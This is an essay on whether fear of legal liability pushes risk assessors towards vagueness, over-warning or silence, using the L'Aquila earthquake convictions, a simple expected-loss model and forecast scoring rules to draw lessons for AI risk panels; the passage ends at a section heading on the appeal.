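# Whether fear of legal liability makes risk assessors vague, and what follows for AI panels

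## The claim and the terms needed to test it

On 22 October 2012, a court in L'Aquila, Italy, convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for how they had assessed and communicated seismic risk days before an earthquake killed 309 people in April 2009. An appeal court cleared the scientists two years later (Mackinnon, *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case*, 2014). On the day of the verdict, Roger Musson, a seismologist at the British Geological Survey, told the news agency AFP that it would have a chilling effect on science as a whole. "People will be very cautious about giving an opinion," he said (*Italy quake verdict puts all science on trial*, 2012).

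Musson's warning is one version of the widely held claim that people who assess risks for the public become vague when a court might punish them for what they say. The Global Science Forum of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, began a project on scientific advice because of the convictions and interviewed more than 60 advisers, lawyers and decision-makers. Sgard presented its findings in the slides *Scientific advice for policymaking* (2014). The slides describe a danger that scientists "will change their behavior" as the risk of prosecution grows, but give no count of statements that had changed.

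The claim matters to AI panels, meaning expert bodies that issue official or intergovernmental assessments of AI risks, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. These panels have to decide whether to put a number on the chance of a catastrophe. If fear of liability distorts what assessors write, that is a reason to stop asking them for numbers or to give them a legal shield (any rule that limits liability for risk statements). If it does not, both proposals lose one of the main arguments for them.

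### What people expected to happen

Most of those who commented in the week of the verdict agreed that behaviour would change, but they disagreed about how. Luciano Maiani headed the Major Risks Commission, the expert body that advises Italy's civil protection service, and resigned in protest the day after the verdict. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Will Italy's L'Aquila quake verdict have a chill on science?* he expected the best scientists to offer no professional opinions at all. In the same article, Franco Gabrielli, the head of the civil protection service, instead expected an exponential increase in alarms. Three days after the verdict, he told a parliamentary committee that Italy risked creating a "defensive science" on the model of defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. He said this would ultimately lead to the systematic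 evacuation of the whole country (Camera dei Deputati, *Audizione del Capo del Dipartimento della Protezione civile, prefetto Franco Gabrielli*, 2012).

A few people hoped the conviction would improve how scientists communicate risk. In *Convicting and Maybe Imprisoning Scientists for Bad Risk Communication*, the risk communication consultants Sandman and Lanard (2012) thought the court had punished false reassurance, and that its verdict might remind scientists to be candid about what they did not know.

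The word "cautious" makes the claim harder to test because it has been used in two opposite senses. Musson meant that scientists would say less. *The L'Aquila sentences* (2015), published in the European Physical Society's EPS News, reported that some scientists had become "overly cautious" and raised false or exaggerated alarms, though it gave no figures and named no case. If both silence and excessive warnings counted as confirmation, the prediction could not be proved wrong.

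### From the courtroom to the public

The claim is that legal exposure causes liability fear, that this fear changes how assessors word their risk statements, and that the changed wording leaves the public with a worse idea of the risk. Legal exposure is the actual chance that an assessor faces prosecution, a lawsuit or a sanction over a risk statement, and liability fear is the assessor's own belief about that chance. All three steps must hold for the claim to be true.

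Scientists' fear of liability can easily differ from their actual legal exposure. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the manslaughter verdict for the seismology trial in Italy*, John Beddington, then Britain's chief scientific adviser, said he did not think such a verdict possible in the United Kingdom, and added that the government indemnifies all its advisers in civil cases. Yet the Cambridge statistician David Spiegelhalter said in the same set of comments that the verdict would chill anyone who gives scientific advice. In December 2012, Lucibella reported in the American Physical Society's newspaper that few people in the United States thought the verdict could have the same chilling effect there. But the American Geophysical Union offered scientists a "Lawyer in a Box" at its annual meetings that year and the next, according to EARTH Magazine's *Be prepared*. Legal battles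 over climate research may explain that service just as well as L'Aquila does.

Some people certainly did fear liability. Warner Marzocchi, a seismologist at Italy's national geophysics institute, told Lucibella that he was "really scared to do anything, to say anything". He gave a reason beyond the length of the prison sentences. A doctor accused of negligence can point to accepted practice, but almost no country had a protocol for communicating an earthquake forecast, so a seismologist could not know in advance what a court would call negligent. This is good evidence that liability caused fear, but it is no evidence about wording, since a frightened person may go on writing as before.

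The public may also misunderstand what the assessor wrote. In the Science Media Centre's collection, Bruce Malamud of King's College London pointed out that when scientists call an earthquake "improbable", some people think they mean it will never happen. Sandman and Lanard add that journalists and readers tend to skip over expressions of doubt or dismiss them as self-protection. If they are right, readers can mistake a hedge justified by the evidence for a defensive one, or fail to notice a hedge that is defensive.

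### Five ways to report a 2% risk

Suppose small tremors have shaken a town for several weeks. An assessor privately thinks there is a 2% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more within 30 kilometres of the town in the next seven days. The case is invented, but the number is realistic. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) cites a 1988 analysis of three earthquake-prone areas of Italy, which found that a medium-sized shock in a swarm precedes a major earthquake within several days about 2% of the time. The assessor can do at least five things with this belief.

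| Output | What the assessor publishes | How it compares with the private 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit probability | "The chance of a magnitude 6 or larger earthquake within 30 km in the next seven days is about 2%." | The same |
| Justified hedge | "A large earthquake this week is unlikely, though we have few past cases to go on." | Less precise, but true to the belief and to its limits |
| Vague statement | "The situation is evolving and deserves continued attention." | Fits 2%, 0.02% and 60% equally well |
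| Over-warning | "A large earthquake is likely in the coming days." | Far higher |
| Silence | Nothing | No information |

An explicit probability is a number or a numerical range for a defined event within a stated period. A vague statement fits so many outcomes that none would count against it. A single week cannot discredit a 2% earthquake forecast either, since the forecast allows for both outcomes, but a long series of forecasts can be tested. If the assessor issues a 2% forecast on 100 separate occasions, about two earthquakes should follow. None would be unremarkable, because the chance of that is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. Seven or more would be strong evidence against the forecasts, because correct 2% forecasts would produce that many less than once in 200 such series, assuming the occasions are independent. If the assessor had instead said 100 times that the situation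 deserved attention, no number of earthquakes from zero to 100 would count against those statements.

A hedge is a qualifying word or clause that weakens a claim, whether or not the evidence calls for it. Hedges and vagueness often occur in the same sentence. At the L'Aquila meeting, according to the minutes that Hall quotes, the geophysicist Enzo Boschi called a repeat of the city's 1703 earthquake unlikely in the short term, and added that "the possibility cannot be totally excluded". "Unlikely" is a loose claim, but a run of large earthquakes after such statements would refute it. The second half is compatible with any outcome. Still, the whole sentence fairly reports a risk of around 2%, and Mutter (2012), in *Italian seismologists*, judged almost the same wording entirely accurate as science while leaving open whether the scientists had been negligent.

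Over-warning means stating or implying a higher risk than the assessor believes, to avoid blame for a missed event (harm that comes without adequate warning). An assessor who believes the risk is 2%, says so, and advises people in old stone houses to sleep elsewhere is taking a precaution rather than over-warning, since a 2% chance of being crushed may well justify a few nights away. *The dark side of risk and crisis communication* (Scolobig, 2015) describes a less obvious form of over-warning, in which Italian emergency managers issued weather and flood alerts whenever an automatic threshold was crossed, regardless of their own judgment. Such an alert can overstate the risk without containing a false statement.

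Silence is the easiest of the five to miss, because a study that compared only published forecasts would overlook everyone who had chosen it. Boschi told Hall in 2011, before the trial began, that he had stopped answering journalists' questions. In *Implications of legal scrutiny processes*, Bretton, Gottsmann and colleagues (2015) use the political scientist Christopher Hood's term "abstinence" for the general strategy of not providing a service that attracts blame.

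Wording is defensive when the speaker chooses it to protect themselves and it differs from what they believe the evidence supports. Vague statements, over-warnings and needless hedges can all be defensive. A vague statement can also come from bad drafting, or from a committee that could not agree on anything more precise.

### The kinds of legal exposure

Criminal negligence is carelessness so harmful or so serious that the state prosecutes it, and it can lead to prison. *Victims of the earthquake v. Barberi et al*, a case note, records that the L'Aquila court applied the Italian offences of negligent homicide and negligent personal injury. English law also allows the prosecution of an adviser whose bad advice leads to a death. But ordinary negligence is not enough, and a jury must find the conduct so bad in all the circumstances that it amounts to a crime, according to *Scientific advice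 to government*, a note on legal liability that Britain's Government Office for Science issued in 2014 in response to L'Aquila.

In a civil negligence case, an injured person sues for money and has to show that the adviser owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent professional, and so caused a foreseeable loss of a kind that courts compensate. The duty is hard to establish when the advice was given to the general public. The Government Office for Science describes the case of a Bangladeshi man who fell ill with arsenic poisoning after a British research council had surveyed the country's water without testing for arsenic. The House of Lords held that the council owed him no duty because the relationship between them was too distant. For the same reason, the Office doubts that a weather forecaster addressing millions of people could owe a duty to each of them.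 When a claim succeeds, the institution often pays. In a Chilean case described by Bretton and colleagues, a regional governor dismissed the danger of a tsunami on the radio, and a man who then stayed at home drowned. In 2013 the Supreme Court ordered state institutions, rather than the governor, to compensate his family.

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. It becomes a concern when an assessor says that a particular company's product or building is dangerous, but it hardly arises when the assessment is about an earthquake. Professional sanction means the loss of a post, a licence or the right to hold office, and it can be added to a criminal penalty. Scolobig reports that after a landslide in the southern Italian town of Sarno, a court sentenced the mayor to five years in prison for not ordering an evacuation and barred him from public office.

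These threats can give assessors a motive to exaggerate a danger or to play it down, depending on which case they remember. The mayor of Sarno got into trouble for warning too little. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who was predicting earthquakes around L'Aquila from radon gas, told Hall that a week before the disaster civil protection officials cited him for spreading alarm and forbade him to make public statements.

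### What would count as proof

Hedged sentences in official reports do not by themselves show that lawyers influenced the wording. Scientists hedged their forecasts long before anyone prosecuted them, and they often have to because the evidence is uncertain. Estimates of the earthquake risk during a swarm are one example. The historical figure is 2%, but the Edinburgh seismologist Ian Main, who had served on the international commission that reviewed earthquake forecasting after L'Aquila, told the Science Media Centre that forecasts based on clusters of tremors would probably give a fraction of 1%, with a large margin of error. An assessor who takes both figures seriously should qualify any estimate.

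Testing the claim means looking for a gap between an assessor's private belief and public wording. If the assessor privately thinks the risk is between 1% and 4%, publishing "1% to 4%" leaves no gap. Publishing "likely", if readers take it to mean more than 50%, puts the risk at least 46 percentage points above the top of the private range. "It cannot be excluded" allows almost anything up to 100%, which widens the range from three points to nearly 100. If new data then leave the assessor less sure, with a private range from almost zero to 20%, and the assessor publishes that range, the forecast is much more hedged but there is still no gap.

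A gap alone does not show that fear of liability caused it, because people also soften their words to please a minister or avoid conflict on a committee. If legal fear is the cause, the gap should grow when legal exposure rises and shrink when it falls. Ideally, a study would also follow similar assessors whose exposure stayed the same. Suppose the average gap rose from 3 to 15 points among assessors who had become easier to prosecute, and from 3 to 10 points among the others over the same period. The increases are 12 and 7 points, so exposure would account for the 5-point difference. This comparison could understate the effect if the verdict also frightened assessors abroad. Sandy Steacy, an earthquake physicist at the University of Ulster, expected it to chill her field throughout Europe. A fall in the gap as soon as a law protecting assessors took effect would help settle whether liability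 was the cause, since general nervousness about a famous trial should not disappear that suddenly.

Private belief is the hardest part to observe. Anonymous surveys, internal estimates and the minutes of closed meetings can capture it if someone wrote them down before the outcome was known. The L'Aquila minutes fail that condition, because Boschi told Hall that nobody prepared them until after the earthquake. The careful hedge they attribute to Boschi therefore doesn't prove that the experts were hedging before prosecutors took an interest.

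## How legal exposure could change what an assessor says

The threat of a lawsuit could push an assessor towards silence, alarm or vagueness, depending on the personal loss the assessor expects from each. A small model makes this exact by assuming that the assessor picks whichever statement has the lowest expected personal loss and cares about nothing else. Hardly anyone is that selfish, but the assumption separates the effect of liability from honesty, habit and other influences on a risk statement.

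### The threshold for warning

The assessor in our example privately believes that the probability p of a large earthquake near the town this week is 2%. We assume for now that the assessor can only warn that a large earthquake is likely or give no warning. A warning followed by an earthquake does the assessor no harm, and neither does silence followed by a quiet week. A missed earthquake does harm M, which combines the chance of a prosecution or lawsuit, the likely penalty and the legal fees. A false alarm does harm F, which might be ridicule, angry hoteliers or a citation for spreading panic. M and F can be measured in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

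An assessor who gives no warning pays M with probability p, so the expected cost is pM. An assessor who warns pays F with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. Warning is cheaper when

(1 − p)F < pM.

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), and therefore

p > F / (F + M).

If F is 1 and M is 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, and an assessor who puts the probability at 2% gives no warning. If M rises to 99, the threshold falls to 1% and the same assessor warns, even though the hazard has not changed.

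Medicine has used this kind of reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should test or treat. The harms and benefits there are the patient's, whereas M and F fall on the assessor, so an assessor's threshold can differ from the public's. Suppose a needless evacuation does the public 1 unit of harm and an unannounced earthquake does 30. The public's threshold is then 1/31, or about 3%. An assessor with a personal threshold of 1% will raise alarms that do the public more harm than good. An assessor with a personal threshold of 5% will keep quiet when the probability is 4%, even though people should leave. More liability would improve the second assessor's warnings, so liability does not always distort what assessors say.

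The law probably makes M much larger than F. *Liability for Disaster Predictions* (2014), a page from Louisiana State University's law school, asks whether the L'Aquila case requires scientists to state the worst possible outcome instead of a probability. It acknowledges that people might also sue over unnecessary evacuations, but says such claims would be much harder to prove when the danger never arrived.

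### When vagueness is cheapest

The assessor could also make a vague statement, such as "the situation deserves continued attention". The assessor then loses V1 if the earthquake happens and V0 if it does not. V0 is above zero because people complain that the experts were no use. V1 will often be well below M, because the assessor can point out afterwards that nobody told the town it was safe. The expected loss is pV1 + (1 − p)V0.

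The table gives the expected costs for p = 2%, F = 1 and V0 = 0.5. All the costs are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| What courts do after a missed event | No warning | Warning | Vague statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish mildly (M = 19, V1 = 4) | **0.38** | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Punish silence severely, vagueness much less (M = 99, V1 = 20) | 1.98 | 0.98 | **0.89** |
| Punish both severely (M = 99, V1 = 90) | 1.98 | **0.98** | 2.29 |

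When punishment is mild, the assessor gives no warning. When both penalties rise about fivefold, the assessor becomes vague. If courts then punish vagueness almost as hard as silence, the assessor over-warns, raising the alarm about an earthquake that he or she thinks has a 2% chance of happening. The third row is plausible, because the judge who sent the L'Aquila case to trial accused the defendants of giving "imprecise, incomplete and contradictory information", according to Popular Science's *Should Scientists Be Held Legally Responsible for Their Results?* (2012).

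So legal exposure can produce either vagueness or over-warning, depending on what courts punish and on the assessor's belief, p. Vagueness has a lower expected penalty than silence when p is above V0 / (V0 + M − V1), and a lower one than warning when p is below (F − V0) / (F − V0 + V1). Vagueness therefore has the lowest expected penalty for beliefs between 3.2% and 11.1% under the mild penalties, and between 0.63% and 2.4% under those in the second row. As liability rises, an assessor who believes 2% moves into the vague range, but one who believes 5% moves out of it and issues a warning. A study that averaged over both might find no change in vagueness. In the third row, the lower limit is above the upper one, so vagueness never has the lowest expected penalty.

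Doctors also have a middle option, which is to order a test when a disease is too likely to ignore but not likely enough to treat. Unlike a vague statement to the public, a test provides information.

The model can also include resignation. If resigning carries a penalty of 0.8 whatever happens, it is better for the assessor than all three options in the second and third rows, and the public loses the assessor.

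### Publishing the number

Suppose the assessor can also publish the 2% itself. Say the assessor's loss from doing so is 0.3 if there is no earthquake, since journalists may turn the figure into an alarming headline. If there is an earthquake, the loss depends on whether courts judge the method, meaning how competently the assessor used the available data and how honestly they reported the result, or only the outcome, meaning whether the town got a warning.

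Let M be 99 and V1 be 20, as in the second row. If courts judge the method, and publishing the number costs 10 after an earthquake and 0.3 in a quiet week, its expected cost is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.3, or 0.49. That is lower than the expected cost of warning, vagueness or silence. If courts judge the outcome, and publishing the number costs 99 after an earthquake, its expected cost is 2.27, the highest of the four. The result doesn't depend much on the 0.3, because when courts judge the method, publishing the number has the lowest expected cost until its cost in a quiet week reaches about 0.70.

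But it depends heavily on trust in the courts, because an assessor cannot know in advance which kind of court will hear the case. With these costs, a 22% chance of a court that judges by the outcome is enough to make vagueness the cheapest option again.

In principle, American negligence law judges how a defendant made a decision, given only what the defendant knew before the accident. Under Judge Learned Hand's widely cited test, a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability, which is the threshold idea in another form. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, examined whether people can apply this test once they know what happened. They played 76 Stanford students a recording about a city that could pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator to prevent a possible $1 million flood. The precaution was worth its price only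 if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. Among students who heard the case as a planning meeting, 24% wanted to hire the operator, while 57% of those who heard nearly the same evidence as a trial after a flood held the city liable for not hiring one. The recorded judge also warned half of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways things could have gone, but this made no difference.

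Hindsight bias affects judges as well as students. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which professional judges who knew that harm had occurred found it more foreseeable, and therefore found negligence more often.

A recorded probability might reduce this bias. Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, told online participants about a farmer who spent her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers' lodgings. Some read that the river stayed low, and others that a flood killed a worker and two children. Those who read about the deaths rated the farmer more negligent. When an expert witness in another version put the prior chance of a flood at 5%, the difference in negligence ratings fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. The effect of the deaths on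 blame and punishment also fell by about half, but by only about a quarter in a second story, about a speeding driver. The witness in these stories was neutral, whereas an assessor on trial would be offering their own number in their defence, and the prosecution could attack it.

*When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, tested how the wording of a forecast affects the forecaster's credibility after an unlikely event happens. A fictional volcanologist said that lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres, or that there was a 20% likelihood of it, and the lava then went further. The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, but least with the number alone and most with the word alone. In a second experiment, on a flood and a forest fire, a range of 10% to 30% did about as well as the single figure. This suggests that a number need not look worse than a word after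 a disaster. However, the experiments measured credibility rather than findings of negligence, and "unlikely" is a firmer claim than "deserves continued attention".

### Why one earthquake cannot refute a 2% forecast

A court misreads the evidence if it punishes an assessor for a 2% forecast just because the earthquake happened. When 2% is the correct forecast for a week, an earthquake still happens in about one such week in 50.

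The earthquake can still be some evidence against the forecast. Suppose a court is initially 95% sure that 2% was the right figure, and the only alternative is that the true risk was 20%. The earthquake is ten times more probable under the alternative, so the court's confidence should drop to about 66%. That drop is significant, but it falls well short of proving the assessor wrong. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, treats outcomes as possible evidence about the earlier probability and criticises courts for having no consistent approach to them.

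The usual measure for a long series of forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (r − x)², where r is the published probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) prove in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* that the true probability gets the best expected score, so a forecaster gains nothing on average by exaggerating or understating the risk.

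This holds only if someone scores every forecast. If earthquakes occur in two of 100 weeks, an honest forecaster who says 2% every week gets an average score of 0.02, while an alarmist who says 60% every week gets 0.36, which is far worse. But in the two weeks with earthquakes, the honest forecaster scores 0.96 and the alarmist 0.16, so anyone who looked only at those weeks would promote the alarmist.

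*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites L'Aquila as an example of people examining forecasts only after a disaster. It also simulates an "extremist" who always adds a large constant to the ideal forecast. Over 10,000 cases, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten times that of the ideal forecaster (6.96 against 0.67), but among the most extreme 5% of outcomes it was lower (1.61 against 2.12). In the threshold formula, ignoring the quiet weeks amounts to setting F to zero, which makes the threshold zero, so the assessor does best by always warning.

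In *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, Tichy (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened, and then checking how often the event followed in each group.

Even this is hard when disasters are rare. In the 100-week example, a forecaster who said 0% every week would have an average Brier score of 0.0200, against 0.0196 for the honest forecaster. The scores barely differ, although the first forecaster told the town that an earthquake was impossible. The logarithmic score, another common measure, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% before an event that happens. Serafini and colleagues suggest it may suit alarm systems better, because overconfidence there can lead to deaths.

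No scoring rule can make up for a lack of events, though. Seismologists calculated a probability of about 0.1% for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before it struck, according to Serafini and colleagues. They worked out what it would take to tell a forecast of 0.1% from one a third as large. With 10,000 forecasts, any total between 2 and 12 earthquakes is inconclusive. If 0.1% is exactly right, about ten earthquakes should occur, and the test will fail to identify the better forecast roughly four times in five. One town with weekly forecasts would take 192 years to accumulate 10,000 of them.

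Seismologists can build a track record sooner by pooling forecasts from many regions. Pooling can't produce one for a catastrophe that has never happened, or that could happen only once, so a court or a critic can only examine how the assessor arrived at the number.

### Where the model breaks

M depends on how likely the assessor thinks a conviction is. Suppose a conviction would do the assessor 1,000 units of harm and the real chance of one after a missed event is 1.9%, which would make M 19. After reading about a famous trial, the assessor puts the chance at 9.9% and chooses words as if M were 99, even though no law has changed. If the feared penalty for vagueness rises in the same proportion, fear of liability alone moves the assessor from silence to vagueness. Similarly, a reform that lowered the real chance would not affect wording if nobody noticed it.

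People also don't reliably minimise expected costs. *The threshold model revisited* notes that doctors act at probabilities above or below the theory's thresholds, depending on context. An assessor may worry about prison far more than its probability warrants, or not at all until a colleague is sentenced.

The model treats the 2% as fixed, but a frightened assessor could also work harder on the estimate. Bigus and Georgiou modelled this in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, for company auditors who expect judges to underrate their effort. If the bias is mild, auditors do more work than the public benefits from, because the extra work protects them from liability. If it is strong, satisfying the judge would take too much work, so they do the efficient amount and accept that they will sometimes pay damages. Caution therefore need not keep rising with legal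 risk.

Often the assessor doesn't make the final choice alone. Some institutions set the warning threshold in advance. In an example from *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025), a forecaster who sees a 66% chance of more than 100 millimetres of rain in Sydney has to classify it as "likely", and an orange warning follows. The forecaster's own M and F no longer determine whether a warning is issued, though the forecaster might still report a different probability because of them. Taggart and Wilke point out that where the categories are loosely defined, two forecasters with the same belief can issue different warnings. This means personal costs could again affect the warning.

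Lawyers and press officers who edit a statement have their own incentives. A lawyer gets little of the blame when a statement turns out to be useless. If V0 is 0.1 for the lawyer instead of 0.5, and the other values are those in the second row, vagueness is the lawyer's best choice for any probability between about 0.13% and 4.3%. That range is more than twice as wide as the assessor's. Vague wording in a published report could therefore come from a reviewer's caution even if the assessor wrote a clear number.

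M and F can include damage to reputation as well as legal losses. In the flood-warning simulations of *Socio-meteorology* (2021), the best warning threshold was higher when false alarms damaged public trust more than missed floods did, and this effect grew as forecasts became more accurate. Suppose that, for an individual assessor, 60 of the 99 units in M are legal and 39 are reputational. Abolishing liability cuts M to 39 and, if V1 falls in proportion, V1 to about 8. At a 2% risk, the expected loss is then 0.78 from silence, 0.98 from a warning and 0.65 from vagueness, so an assessor who was vague before the reform stays vague after it.

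## What the L'Aquila courts punished

Three criminal courts ruled on the L'Aquila case, and they punished different things. In 2012 the trial court convicted seven people for a risk assessment it considered too vague to be useful. The appeal court and the Supreme Court upheld only the conviction of Bernardo De Bernardinis, an official who told a television reporter there was no danger.

### The week before the earthquake

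Small tremors shook L'Aquila throughout the winter of 2008–09 and grew stronger from mid-January (Galluccio 2014, *Terremoto dell'Aquila e responsabilità penale*). After a noticeable tremor, many residents left the house and stayed outside for hours, as their parents had taught them. On 29 March Giampaolo Giuliani, the radon technician, telephoned the mayor of nearby Sulmona to warn of a coming destructive earthquake, and people panicked. A magnitude 4.1 tremor struck the next afternoon. The regional civil protection office responded with a press release saying that it expected no further tremors of any intensity.

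Guido Bertolaso, then head of the national civil protection service, was appalled. That evening he telephoned Daniela Stati, the regional councillor responsible for civil protection, and told her that nobody should ever say such a thing about earthquakes. Investigators recorded the conversation because they were monitoring his calls for an unrelated inquiry. Bertolaso said he was sending Italy's leading experts to L'Aquila the next day and called the visit "more of a media operation". He told Stati the experts would say that a hundred tremors of magnitude 4 were better than silence, because they released energy and the harmful earthquake would then never come.

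De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy and a hydraulic engineer by training, repeated this idea to the local station TV Uno on 31 March, a few minutes before the experts met. He said there was no danger, and that the scientific community kept telling him the situation was favourable because energy was being discharged continuously. The tremors were too small to reduce the danger much in this way. An earthquake's energy rises about 32-fold with each unit of magnitude, so it would take roughly 2,000 tremors like that of 30 March to release as much as one earthquake of magnitude 6.3.

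The meeting lasted an hour. A civil protection geologist wrote up a draft from the discussion that is blunter than the official minutes. In the draft, the geophysicist Enzo Boschi says he would rule out the swarm as the prelude to something bigger, and Franco Barberi, who chaired the discussion, calls it very unlikely that the tremors would grow stronger. Barberi also asked the group what they could say about the energy theory, but the draft records no answer.

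Three years later the seismologist Claudio Eva told the trial court that he had thought the theory was nonsense. Because Barberi had attributed it to Bertolaso, the head of the service, Eva had not wanted to be too critical and had used a "euphemism to try to say and not say". This is a clear case of an expert not saying what he believed, and by his own account the cause was deference to an official. Eva was on trial when he said this and had a reason to distance himself from the theory, but the admission also reflects badly on him.

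According to the draft, Stati thanked the experts at the end of the meeting for statements that allowed her to reassure the population. On the night of 5 April, two tremors of magnitude 3.9 and 3.5 shook the city before one in the morning. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3.32.

### Vagueness as negligence

Prosecutors charged the seven with causing five injuries and 37 of the 309 deaths. Judge Marco Billi sentenced each to six years in prison and gave his reasons in a judgment released in January 2013 (Tribunale di L'Aquila, 2012). He upheld the charge that their assessment had been "approximate, generic and ineffective" and that they had given incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. He stressed that nobody had accused them of failing to predict the earthquake, raise an alarm or evacuate the city.

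Billi judged the seven experts as public officials and asked whether they had assessed risk for prediction and prevention, as the law required. He rejected the defence's argument that a court could find a scientist unskilled only by comparing what the scientist said with methods that the whole scientific community accepts. He also said that he would judge the experts only on what they could have known on 31 March.

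Billi first complained that the experts contradicted one another. Boschi had said that predictions were impossible, while Barberi had called them extremely difficult. Barberi had also concluded that there was no reason to regard a series of small tremors as the precursor of a strong one. Billi pointed out that people who know too little to predict an earthquake also know too little to rule one out. His point is fair against Barberi's conclusion if Barberi meant that the swarm gave them no information either way, and it is stronger against Boschi's remark in the draft.

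Billi called Boschi's hedged sentence about a repeat of the 1703 earthquake so indeterminate as to be almost unusable. He wrote that describing an event as improbable and then adding that nobody can exclude it contributes nothing to a risk assessment, because it offers no basis for even an "embryonic quantification" of the probability. He dismissed the second half as a commonplace used as filler, since nothing in seismology can be excluded absolutely. Eva's remark that one cannot promise there will be no earthquakes in a seismic area struck him as a tautology.

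The court treated a hedge as evidence of criminal negligence, partly because it contained no number. But Billi also listed Boschi's sentence among the statements that had reassured the town. A listener can learn almost nothing from such a sentence about the size of a risk and still gather that the country's best-known seismologist is not worried about it.

### The assessment the judge wanted

Billi started from a standard formula, R = P × V × E, where R is risk, P is the hazard (the likelihood of strong shaking), V is the vulnerability of the buildings, and E is the exposure, which depends on how many people are in harm's way. The risk can still be serious when P is small if V and E are large. For example, a 0.1% chance of an earthquake that would kill 4,000 people means four expected deaths.

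He then compared what the experts could have told one another with what they said.

| Factor | Evidence available by March 2009 | What the experts said at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A 15% chance of a magnitude 5.5 or larger earthquake within ten years, among the highest in Italy; destructive earthquakes in 1349, 1461 and 1703 | Strong earthquakes return after 2,000 to 3,000 years, and one was unlikely soon |
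| Vulnerability | Of 752 masonry buildings surveyed in the city, 555 were of medium to high vulnerability | Tremors like these would damage only fragile parts such as ceilings and cornices |
| Exposure | A repeat of the worst historical earthquake would kill 4,000 to 14,500 people | Nothing |

Several defendants had helped produce this evidence. Barberi had run the building survey, and he, Boschi and Bertolaso had two years earlier signed the article with the estimate of deaths. Billi wrote that knowing such things and failing to present them to the group amounted to "the death of knowledge".

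The experts replied that specialists take much for granted when they talk to each other, but their own testimony undermined this. Eva admitted that he did not know there had been a swarm when he set out for the meeting, and learned only afterwards that swarms had preceded earlier L'Aquila earthquakes. Another defendant, Giulio Selvaggi, had known. De Bernardinis, who had to turn the discussion into practical measures, said nobody had told him about precursors.

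Billi's accusation that Boschi had contradicted his own institute's forecasts was weaker, because L'Aquila could be one of the most dangerous places in Italy and an earthquake there could still be unlikely in the short term. A 15% chance over ten years works out at about 0.03% for an average week. The swarm raised that figure, but even the 0.1% that Serafini and colleagues report is small.

Billi made a worse mistake with a paper that Boschi had published in 1995. It put the probability of an earthquake of magnitude 5.9 or more in the L'Aquila area at practically 1, both for the next five years and for the next twenty. No such earthquake came in the first five years. Warner Marzocchi, who testified at the trial, said that the study had therefore failed, and Boschi called it obsolete. Billi found both men "ungenerous", because the earthquake had come within the twenty years and the forecast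 had proved far from wrong. But a forecast of near certainty that is wrong over its first period has failed badly. Only someone who knew about the 2009 earthquake would defend it, and Billi had promised to avoid such hindsight.

His advice on wording was also hard to follow. He listed many sentences that the experts should not have said. One was Selvaggi's statement that smaller shocks had preceded some recent earthquakes by days or weeks, but that many swarms had ended without one. This statement was accurate, balanced and more informative than most of what the others said. An expert who studied the judgment would learn which facts to bring to a meeting, but could not be sure how to phrase them safely.

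### From words to deaths

To convict anyone of manslaughter, Billi also had to find that the victims died because of what the experts said. He attributed the deaths to a combination of the earthquake, the weak buildings, and the presence of people inside them. He considered the experts responsible for the third cause if their reassurance had led the victims to give up the habit of leaving the house.

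Italian courts usually establish causation with a "covering law", a scientific generalisation that connects the conduct to the harm. In *Franzese*, a 2002 medical case, the Supreme Court ruled that this generalisation can be a weak statistical regularity, or even come from common experience, so long as the evidence in the particular case excludes other explanations.

The prosecution's expert, the anthropologist Antonello Ciccozzi, drew on a theory from social psychology, Serge Moscovici's idea of social representations. According to this theory, people who face something frightening and unfamiliar adopt an explanation from a trusted authority and act on it, and in Western societies no authority carries more weight than science. The defence expert Mario Morcellini replied that people do not simply react to official messages. He said they change their habits slowly and tend to follow those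 around them. Billi answered that a flu virus also affects people differently, yet nobody doubts that it causes flu.

The comparison doesn't quite work, because researchers have tested the effects of viruses on large numbers of people. Nobody had surveyed the residents of L'Aquila to find out whether those who heard about the meeting stayed indoors more often than those who hadn't. Billi acknowledged that Ciccozzi had examined only the testimony in the case. So the only evidence of why people had stayed at home was what their relatives and friends remembered more than two years later.

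Billi tested that testimony case by case. For each victim he asked what the person used to do after tremors, whether they had learned the outcome of the meeting, and whether they then behaved differently. The contents list of the Tribunale di L'Aquila judgment shows that he accepted the causal link for 29 of the 37 deaths and four of the five injuries. One of the deaths he excluded was an engineering student's. The student's fiancée testified that the couple had always gone outside after a tremor, but his flatmate said that they had never left the flat before 30 March. Billi had the two witnesses confront each other, and neither changed their account.

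The fiancée also remembered that on the last night the student tried to calm her by saying that, according to the scientists, the tremor had released energy. Her evidence suggests that the message that reached people was the one De Bernardinis gave on television, and that the hedges in the minutes did not correct it.

### What survived on appeal

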